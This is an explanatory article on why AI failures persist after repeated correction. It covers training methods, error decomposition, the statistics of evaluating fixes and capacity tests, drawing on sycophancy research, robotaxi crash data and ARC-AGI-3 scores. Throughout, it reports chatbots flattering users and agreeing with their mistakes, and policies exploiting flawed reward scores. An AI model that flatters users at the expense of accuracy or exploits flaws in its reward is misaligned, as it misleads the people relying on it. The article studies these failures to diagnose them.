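# Why some AI failures survive repeated correction, and how to find the cause

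## How feedback changes a model, and where a correction can fail

Developers constantly correct AI systems, before and after release, by rating answers, writing better ones, taking the wheel of a test car, or adding a rule to the software around a model. Many of these corrections work. A persistent failure is an unwanted behavior that remains frequent under comparable conditions after corrections aimed at it. The same behavior can have several causes, and a correction that addresses one may not affect another.

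A chatbot might agree with a user who says a sum is 41 when it is 43. Even after raters mark such answers down thousands of times and the company trains on the ratings, the next version might still agree with users' mistakes. Researchers call this habit sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

Some forms of sycophancy have faded. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects was among the 22 findings that had largely disappeared, but praise that follows the user's preference had grown stronger. The trend across models has exceptions, including three small open models tested in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which still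 gave up correct answers under pressure at rates between 43% and 68%.

### The path of a correction

Corrective feedback is any signal meant to change a behavior, such as a label, a rating, a demonstration, a reward, a human takeover, or a software fix. Someone has to notice a failure before feedback can correct it, and the people best placed to notice sycophancy may like it. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI models affirm users' actions 49% more often than crowdsourced human respondents do, and that people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic AI were more eager to keep using it.

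Next, a grader, which can be a person, a program, or another AI, scores the behavior. Developers then turn the score into a training signal, a quantity that an optimization algorithm can push up or down. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the model computes. Finally, the changed system goes into use, including in situations that no grader scored.

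The weights determine the policy, the function from what a system observes to what it does. A language model's policy maps the text so far to a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the policy. For a chatbot, this is usually one full answer to one prompt.

### Four kinds of correction

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on examples of the wanted output. Someone writes or selects a good answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training lowers the loss

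$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they define, $y_t$ for the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives the tokens of the good answer higher probability. Each training step computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way.

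Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, uses this same loss. The difference is that SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns only from the answers. Lambert says around a million prompts are enough for an excellent result. Five thousand corrected answers would make up half a percent of such a set. SFT also doesn't explicitly penalize the bad answer, which becomes less likely only because the good one becomes more likely.

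Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. The usual loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big).$$

Here $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with weights $\phi$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores an agreeing answer 2 and a correcting answer 1. It predicts that a rater will prefer the agreeing answer with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If the rater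 prefers the correction, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap between the two scores. The formula includes the rater's choice but no measure of truth, so the reward model learns what raters chose, whether or not it was true.

The policy then trains against these scores, under the objective

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

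The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts $x$ from a training set $D$ and over answers $y$ that the current policy generates. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. As Lambert explains, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one allows more optimization for reward, including reward that the scoring model assigns by mistake.

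The penalty alone can make a failure persist, even when the reward model scores the answers correctly. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, one that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. If the starting model agrees 90% of the time and the reward model scores the correction one point higher, the best policy under the objective still agrees 77% of the time with $\beta = 1$. With the same rewards and a smaller penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, it agrees less than once in a thousand.

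To climb towards this optimum, developers commonly use a policy gradient method. In its basic form the model generates an answer $y$, the reward model scores it, and the weights change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(r_\phi(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small step size, $b$ is a baseline such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that most increases the probability of the answer just generated. (Developers can charge the KL penalty by subtracting it from the reward.) An answer that beats the baseline becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely.

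Some limits of marking down follow from this update. The model only gets feedback on answers it generates. If every sampled answer agrees with the user and earns the same low score, the average equals each score, so $r_\phi - b$ is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. If one answer scores lower than the rest, the update makes that wording less likely, but some of the lost probability may go to another way of agreeing. The whole answer also gets a single score, which covers hundreds of tokens regardless of which ones contained the mistake. Working out which steps or internal computations earned a reward or penalty is called the credit assignment problem.

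Engineers often train robots and self-driving cars by imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded expert actions. The loss has the same form as in SFT, with camera images and other sensor readings in place of the prompt and steering or motor commands in place of the tokens. To collect corrections, a person watches the system work and takes over when it is about to fail. Engineers add the person's actions from that moment on to the training data and train again. These recordings help because they cover situations the machine itself got into, where small errors may already have compounded and which an expert driving alone would seldom reach. But the recordings start only at the takeover, so they show how to escape a bad position. The mistake that led there may have come several seconds earlier, in a stretch with no corrected action.

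The remaining kind of correction is a hand-made software fix: a filter on outputs, a fixed rule such as a speed limit near schools, or a line in the system prompt (the instructions developers place before the user's conversation). Lambert mentions that developers use system prompts to "patch behaviors". Such a fix takes little work and takes effect immediately, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and a filter or rule covers only the cases its author thought of.

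### Five ways to lose a correction

Five causes can explain why a failure outlives its corrections, and each acts at a different place on the path.

A system has missing capacity when no setting of its weights would produce the right behavior with the inputs and computing time it has. The correction still reaches the weights, but no change to them will fix the failure. The simplest example is a camera too coarse to resolve a distant sign.

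When data is missing, the system could learn the behavior, but the relevant examples never entered the feedback path, or so few entered that other examples outweighed them. The gap arises at the start of the path, when people notice and record failures.

A conflicting objective arises at the scoring step, when the grader rewards behavior other than what developers want, or when another part of the objective, such as the KL penalty, works against the correction. Training then produces the failure by optimizing the objective correctly.

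Feedback may also never change the computation that causes the failure, because something goes wrong between scoring the answers and updating the weights. The sampled answers may all get the same score, or training may credit the wrong steps. Training can also change the model's visible output without changing the internal process behind the failure.

Lastly, the conditions of training may differ from the conditions of use, which researchers call distribution shift. The corrected behavior then appears in the situations the developers trained on but not in those users bring, so a correction can fail even after training has succeeded.

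Any of the five causes could explain why the chatbot agrees. It may be unable to do the sum. Its training set may contain few examples of polite correction. Raters may have preferred agreement whenever it was well phrased. Every answer it sampled in training may have agreed with the user, so the penalties canceled out. Or it may correct users reliably in short test questions but stop forty messages into a friendly conversation. More than one cause can apply at once, and a transcript of the failure looks much the same in each case.

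### How the causes relate to the standard split of error

Learning theory has an older way of dividing up what goes wrong. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, consider a learner that receives $n$ examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution $P$ and picks a prediction function from a family $\mathcal{F}$, for instance all the functions that one network can compute with different weights. A loss $\ell$ measures how bad each prediction is, and $R(f)$ denotes the average loss of a function $f$ over $P$. Four functions matter. The best possible one is $f^*$. The best one inside the family is $f^*_{\mathcal{F}}$. The one that fits the $n$ examples best is $f_n$. The one the training algorithm actually returns, since it stops before reaching a perfect fit, is $\tilde f_n$. The excess error then splits exactly:

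$$R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f^*_{\mathcal{F}}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f^*_{\mathcal{F}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

Bottou and Bousquet average each term over random draws of the training set. Approximation error comes from a family too limited to contain the right function, estimation error from having only $n$ examples, and optimization error from imperfect training. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, still uses all three parts for neural networks. It calls estimation error "statistical error" and measures optimization error by the fit to the training examples.

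Missing capacity corresponds to approximation error, and missing data corresponds mostly to estimation error. Feedback that never reaches the computation causing the failure corresponds only partly to optimization error, because a model can fit its training examples almost perfectly without changing the faulty mechanism. The optimization error is then small, but the fault remains.

The other two causes have no place in the split at all. Bottou and Bousquet take the loss as given and assume one distribution throughout, which suits their purpose, a study of how computing time limits learning. A deployed system satisfies neither assumption. Let $\ell^*$ be the loss that expresses what the developers really want, and $Q$ the distribution of situations in use. Write $R_{P,\ell}$ for average loss under distribution $P$ and loss $\ell$, and so on for the other combinations. The loss that users experience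 is then

$$R_{Q,\ell^*}(\tilde f_n) = R_{P,\ell}(\tilde f_n) + \underbrace{\big[R_{P,\ell^*}(\tilde f_n) - R_{P,\ell}(\tilde f_n)\big]}_{\text{wrong target}} + \underbrace{\big[R_{Q,\ell^*}(\tilde f_n) - R_{P,\ell^*}(\tilde f_n)\big]}_{\text{distribution shift}}.$$

The three standard errors are all part of the first term on the right. Reducing them to zero doesn't remove either of the bracketed gaps, and can even widen them, since a policy that optimizes a flawed score more thoroughly may exploit the flaw more. In RLHF the correspondence is looser, because the policy changes the distribution it learns from by generating its own answers, but both gaps remain.

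If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, a reward model that fits those comparisons perfectly scores agreement higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same raters will give a more precise estimate of that 0.41, but the reward will still favor agreement. When a failure comes from too few examples, more of them do help. In the classical results that Bottou and Bousquet cite, excess error shrinks at a rate between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$ for $n$ examples, so halving it takes two to four times as much data.

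### Why the cause decides the remedy

If the model lacks capacity, the team needs a larger model, better sensors or more computing time per answer. If the training data lacks certain cases, the team has to collect them. A conflicting objective requires a different grader or reward weighting. If the feedback carries no signal, the team has to change how the model samples answers or how credit is assigned. Distribution shift requires training and testing under the conditions of use. These are separate projects, often with separate staff and budgets, and a wrong choice can waste months of labeling or a full training run.

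For sycophancy, the choice is still disputed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases the behavior when answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among high-reward answers, which suggests repairing the reward. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT, and they warn that fixes confined to the preference stage may be insufficient. The findings are compatible because the theorem's condition may hold in one model and not in another. A developer still has to find out which case applies before paying for new preference data.

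A successful remedy also doesn't prove what caused the failure. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes earlier work that reduced sycophancy, either with synthetic training examples that separate truth from the user's opinion or by changing the reward signal. Its own method fine-tunes internal features linked to the behavior. Enough good examples can outweigh a bad reward without correcting it, so the failure may return when the next round of training applies the same reward.

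Partial success can also mislead, because a falling failure rate is easy to read as proof that the current remedy only needs more time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o when both were tested in the chat interface, but the updated models still showed substantial levels of such behavior.

The worst outcome is a fix that hides the symptom. If engineers add a filter that rewrites any answer opening with "You're right", the measured rate of agreement may drop within a day. But the model behind the filter has not changed, and it may still agree in words that the filter misses. Raters also stop seeing the most obvious failures, so those examples no longer reach the training set, and the next model learns even less about them.

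## Checking that the same failure really persists

A failure that seems to have survived several corrections may not have persisted. The system may have more users than before, a second fault may look like the first, or the fix may never have reached the version in use. Checking for these possibilities takes hours or days, much less time than another round of training.

### Rates and opportunities

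To compare versions, a team needs the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Suppose a robotaxi company logs 20 bad lane merges in each of four successive quarters, while its fleet drives 1 million miles in the first quarter and doubles its mileage every quarter after that. The rate falls from 20 per million miles to 2.5, although the constant count could make the company's corrections look ineffective.

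Public crash data rarely allow this division. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that the counts are not adjusted for either. It also warns that several reports may describe one crash, and provides a "Same Incident ID" field for matching them. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes because it learns of more of them. In 2026 the insurers' safety institute, IIHS, asked NHTSA to require standardized reports of miles driven.

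Even a per-mile rate can be misleading, because some miles are riskier than others. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, gives an example from one robotaxi service's expansion across San Francisco. The service's early test areas had a lower baseline crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense districts, and the baseline rate for its mix of streets was over 30% above the county's. A fleet that drove exactly as before would therefore have crashed more often per mile. The best denominator counts the situations in which the failure can occur, as closely as the logs permit. For a merging failure, that means merges attempted instead of miles, and for a sycophantic chatbot, conversations in which the user makes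 a mistake.

### What a small test can show

After a fix, a team might run 300 trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

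By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If the old failure rate was 0.5%, an unchanged system would pass that test 22% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that the rate has fallen. It takes about 600 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to the old rate.

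The rule ignores everything known before the test. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for including that knowledge, and warn that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to a bad decision if someone later relies on it. For a persistent failure, the previous version's failure rate is an obvious thing to include.

When both versions fail sometimes, the team can put a 95% confidence interval around the difference between their rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, measured on $n_1$ and $n_2$ trials:

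$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

Suppose the old version fails on 60 of 500 prompts and the new one on 45 of 500. The failure rate has dropped from 12% to 9%, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.8 to 6.8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no improvement.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both versions the same questions and analyzing the difference on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for both versions, and pairing removes that shared variation. If both versions fail on 29 of the 500 prompts, only the old one fails on another 31, and only the new one fails on another 16, the interval narrows to between 0.3 and 5.7 points, so the same 1,000 answers now show an improvement.

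Related questions make a test score less certain. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was about three times larger after allowing for questions that share a passage. The test is therefore about as precise as one with roughly 1,000 unrelated questions. Many reported gains are smaller than such errors. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, notes that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

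The formula above is also unreliable in small tests. In *Position*, a paper on error bars for language model tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that its interval has zero width when a model never fails, as if the result were certain. For tests with fewer than a few hundred items, they recommend the Wilson interval, a standard correction, or a Bayesian interval. With no failures in 20 trials, the Bayesian interval that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand runs from 0.1% to 16%.

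### Failures that stayed and failures that returned

Failure rates from earlier versions can show whether a failure persisted or went away and came back. If the last three versions failed 12%, 11% and 12% of the time, the corrections never worked. If the rates were 12%, 1% and 12%, a correction worked and something later undid it. Then the team can set aside most theories about why the system can't learn the behavior and look at what changed between the last two versions, such as the training data, the reward or the system prompt. Testing saved intermediate copies of the model can narrow down when the failure returned.

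To compare versions, the team has to run all of them on the same prompts with the same grader. Old scores can't be reused if the grader has changed, because a stricter grader can make a fixed failure seem to return.

The team must also check that the version under test contains the correction. New examples may arrive after the training data are frozen, or a filter may discard them. Large models take so long to train that the next one may already be in training when the team finds the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company began training GPT-5.5 before it had traced a habit of mentioning goblins.

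A released fix may also be inactive. After a recall of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, an update added a more pronounced slowdown to alert drivers when the system disengaged. Fortune (2024) reported that drivers had to turn this function on themselves, and that investigators asked Tesla how many had done so. In a letter to Tesla that year, NHTSA counted 20 crashes of cars with the recall fix installed. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera obscured, the agency found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the fix. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of one part of the remedy, so cars with the fix may not all have had the same software. The 20 crashes show that the fix didn't end the problem, but determining whether the crash rate fell would require the miles driven.

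### Sorting failures into clusters

Failures that look alike may have different causes, as investigators found when Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses. When they do, an overall failure rate can hide real progress. In an invented example, a team tests a chatbot for sycophancy on 1,000 real conversations before a correction and 1,000 after it.

| | Conversations before | Failures before | Conversations after | Failures after |
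|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 800 | 80 (10%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| Personal advice | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 | 132 (22%) |
| All | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

The chatbot became less sycophantic in both kinds of conversation, but the overall rate didn't change because users now ask for advice more often. The table also shows that advice is the area to work on next, since sycophancy is still common there and has nearly disappeared on questions of fact.

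Failures can be sorted by situation, by the step at which the attempt first went wrong, or by what happened just before. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted 1,493 automated-vehicle crashes by pre-crash movement and collision type. Sometimes one group accounts for most of the failures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that one personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

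A version that looks worse overall may be worse only on certain tasks. To detect this, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, recommends splitting the variation in scores into parts due to the system, the task, and the combination of the two.

Sorting failures after the fact can also produce false findings. If failures are divided into 20 groups and each is tested at the 95% level, about one group will, on average, show a change even if nothing has changed. A group is credible when it appears again in failures that weren't used to define it, or when a correction aimed at it lowers its rate without changing the rates of the others.

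### How much feedback there was

A team may think it has corrected a failure 10,000 times when the training data contain far fewer distinct, reliable corrections. For example, 6,000 might be near copies from a few widely shared incidents, and another 1,000 might conflict with a different label on the same case. For half of the remaining 3,000, the raters may have barely agreed on what counts as a failure.

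Contradictory labels weaken the signal no matter how many labels are collected. When 60% of raters preferred the agreeing answer, the reward model scored the two answers 0.41 apart. At 55% the gap would be 0.20, and at 50% it would be zero.

Raw agreement between raters can look high when failures are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 100 of the same 1,000 answers as sycophantic, but only 30 answers appear on both lists. They still agree on 86% of the answers, mostly the harmless ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

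$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged answers at random at the same rate. Here $p_e$ is 82%, so $\kappa$ is 0.22, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A value that low often means that the instructions are unclear. More labels won't help until someone rewrites them.

The reference answers can be wrong too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a customer service test with 50 airline tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. On the other 26, accuracy was significantly higher. The systems also looked better at judging their own chances of success, because the wrong reference answers had made confident correct answers look like overconfident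 mistakes.

### Systematic and random errors

Two systems can fail equally often but in different ways. On ten tasks, each tried many times, one system might always pass eight and always fail the other two, while another passes each task 80% of the time. Both succeed on 80% of attempts. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them with a consistency score, the average over tasks of $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$, where $\hat p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$. The first system scores 1 and the second 0.36. When the team ran 15 models five times on each task, all of them scored low, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

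The bias-variance decomposition measures the same distinction by the size of the errors. If repeated attempts at one task give answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ with mean $\bar a$, and the right answer is $a^*$, then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (a_i - a^*)^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(\bar a - a^*)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

If the correct answer to a sum is 43, a model that answers 41 five times has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 41, 41, 42, 41 and 45 has a mean of 42, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 2.4, which is 71% of its total error of 3.4.

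These attempts should use the same settings as the product. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, makes answers more uniform, but Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise. At temperature zero the model always picks its most probable token, so a model that normally gets a true-or-false question wrong 40% of the time would always get it right, and one that normally gets it wrong 60% of the time would always get it wrong.

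*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied the decomposition to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The idea came from an essay by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that a powerful AI might fail by pursuing no consistent goal, as people often do. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. The tasks included multiple-choice science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety-related behavior such as accepting shutdown.

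On the science and knowledge questions the team collected 30 answers per question, three for each of ten random sets of example questions in the prompt. The frontier models gave a probability for each option. If $f$ is the set of probabilities from one attempt, $y$ puts all the probability on the correct option $c^*$, and $\bar f$ is the normalized geometric mean of the attempts, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(c^*)\big] = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

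The paper calls the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". On every kind of task, this share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder questions draw longer reasoning, the team also split the answers to each question at the median length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

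Model size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share of error stayed level or rose slightly, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers helped more predictably: with o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. A team facing a mostly random failure can average answers without retraining the model, as long as the task allows several attempts before anything irreversible happens.

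RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected to the name "incoherence" because a nearly perfect model would score as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors were random. Incoherence is variance as a share of total error, so it can rise even while variance falls. If squared bias drops from 9 to 1 and variance drops from 3 to 1, the share rises from 25% to 50%. In the discussion below the critique, members of the research team accepted that the word had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They revised their blog post but defended the finding about task length, which they called extremely robust.

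That finding still doesn't identify a cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the model. For many questions, a long argument can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one, so longer answers would vary more no matter who wrote them. Hägele and colleagues say they did not explore the mechanism. Their calculation also assumes that every reference answer is right, so a model that consistently answers a question correctly would appear biased if the reference answer were wrong.

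RobertM's other objection, which matters more for diagnosis, is that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a tendency to do the wrong thing. A chatbot that answers 41 every time may be unable to do the sum, or it may have learned to agree with the user. Asking it the same question another hundred times would not show which.

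## Testing whether the system is able to do the task

Leaving the user's opinion out of the prompt helps to show whether the chatbot can't do the sum or is agreeing with the user. If it answers 43 when nobody has suggested 41, it can do the sum, and more arithmetic training won't stop it from agreeing with users' wrong answers. If it still answers 41, it may lack the capacity. A lack of capacity can mean any of three different limits, each with its own remedy.

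### Three limits on ability

Some networks can't represent the function their task requires. A textbook example is a classifier that multiplies two inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds a constant $b$, and answers yes if the total is above zero. Suppose it has to answer yes when exactly one of two switches is on, where "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0. With one switch on, the total must be positive, so $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which together give $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. With both switches off or both on, the total must not be positive, so $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, which together give $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. No values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ satisfy both conditions, so no number of corrections will help. Adding a second layer removes the problem, and today's large networks rarely have this limit in such a simple form.

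A network may also fail because it can't do enough computation before it has to answer. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If someone describes 200 swaps of three cups and asks where the ball is, a model that must answer at once has to do all the tracking within those layers, and it may fail unless it has learned a shortcut. If it can write down the ball's position after each swap, it gets another pass through the layers for every token it writes, and the same model may succeed without retraining. A robot that has to issue a command every 20 milliseconds faces a similar limit. A simple first test is to give the system more time.

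The third limit lies in the input. Imagine a robot arm that inserts pegs into holes and has a camera but no sense of touch. At the critical moment the image is the same whether the peg is aligned, which happens 70% of the time, or jammed, which happens 30% of the time. The robot should push an aligned peg and back off from a jammed one. Because the image is the same, the policy must push with the same probability $q$ in both cases, and its error rate is

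$$0.7\,(1-q) + 0.3\,q = 0.7 - 0.4\,q.$$

The best choice is $q = 1$, always pushing, which leaves an error rate of 30%. No label, demonstration, reward or larger network can lower it. A policy that imitates an expert may do worse. If it learns to push at random 70% of the time, as often as the expert did, it errs 42% of the time. In general, the lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error, is the average over observations $o$ of $1 - \max_a P(a \mid o)$, where $P(a \mid o)$ is the probability that action $a$ is the right one given what the system observes.

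Feedback can still change which mistake the robot makes. If the penalty for pushing a jammed peg is five times the penalty for backing off needlessly, the average penalty is 1.5 for pushing and 0.7 for backing off. The best policy is then never to push, so the robot no longer inserts any pegs, but a team that counts only damaged pegs will record a success.

A force sensor that recognizes both states correctly 95% of the time would cut the error rate to 5%. Memory might also help, because the proof covers only one decision from one image, and a record that the peg didn't move at the last push would give the robot more information.

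### Letters inside tokens

Counting letters looks like a similar problem for language models. When a user asks how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then receives three ID numbers instead of the letters.

These numbers, unlike the image of the peg, determine the answer because each one always stands for the same letters, so the Bayes error is zero. The model has to learn from its training text how each of its many thousands of tokens is spelled, and then add up the letters across tokens, which is hard to do in a single pass. Spelling the word out first usually gives each letter its own token and makes the count easy. Frontier models now usually count the letters in ordinary words correctly, and models that reason before answering often spell the word out first. The earlier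 errors came largely from training and the amount of computation per answer, not from a fixed limit of the input.

### Fitting a small batch of failures

To test whether the network can produce the right outputs, engineers can take about 20 failing cases, add the correct answers, and train on only those cases to see whether the training error falls to nearly zero. If it doesn't, they should first look for a bug, such as weights that the optimizer never updates, and then for contradictory labels. For example, if seven of ten identical peg images are labeled "push" and three are labeled "back off", no network can get the loss below 0.61. If the team rules out both bugs and contradictory labels, the likely cause is a limit on what the network can represent.

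A perfect fit shows that the network can map these inputs to these answers and that the training signal reaches its weights, but not that the network has learned a rule. Real photographs of aligned and jammed pegs differ in glare and sensor noise even when nothing useful distinguishes them, so a large network can use those details to memorize the label for each photograph. To check for memorization, the team can test the model on 20 more failures left out of training, or shuffle the answers and train a fresh copy. If the shuffled batch takes no longer to fit, the first fit may have been memorization too.

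Failure on the second batch of 20 doesn't mean the system lacks the capacity to do the task after all, since 20 examples may be too few to learn the rule from.

### Giving a person the same inputs

To test whether a robot's camera feed contains enough information for a task, a person can try the task by driving the robot with only that feed, at the same resolution and frame rate. If the person succeeds, the feed is sufficient. Failure is less conclusive, because the information may be missing or a machine might pick up a pattern that people don't notice. The comparison works only if the person has the same inputs as the robot, which is easy to get wrong.

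The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, and the model receives each frame as text. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. People can solve every game. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for puzzle skill, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The models seemed to lack an ability that people have.

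But the people had kept their memories, while the model had lost much of its own. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) examines the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest moves as well. The model could see recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI reported one score for both changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

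Later models show the same gap. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 70.3% on the standard setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

A team that knew only the 70.3% might have blamed the model for failures caused by the setup. ARC Prize still defends the standard setup, arguing, according to The Decoder, that a common setup keeps the comparison between companies fair. ARC Prize adds that the standard setup provides all the information needed to solve each game but leaves the model to decide what to write in its notes, and that a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. On this view, a low score reflects a real weakness in note-taking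 rather than in solving puzzles.

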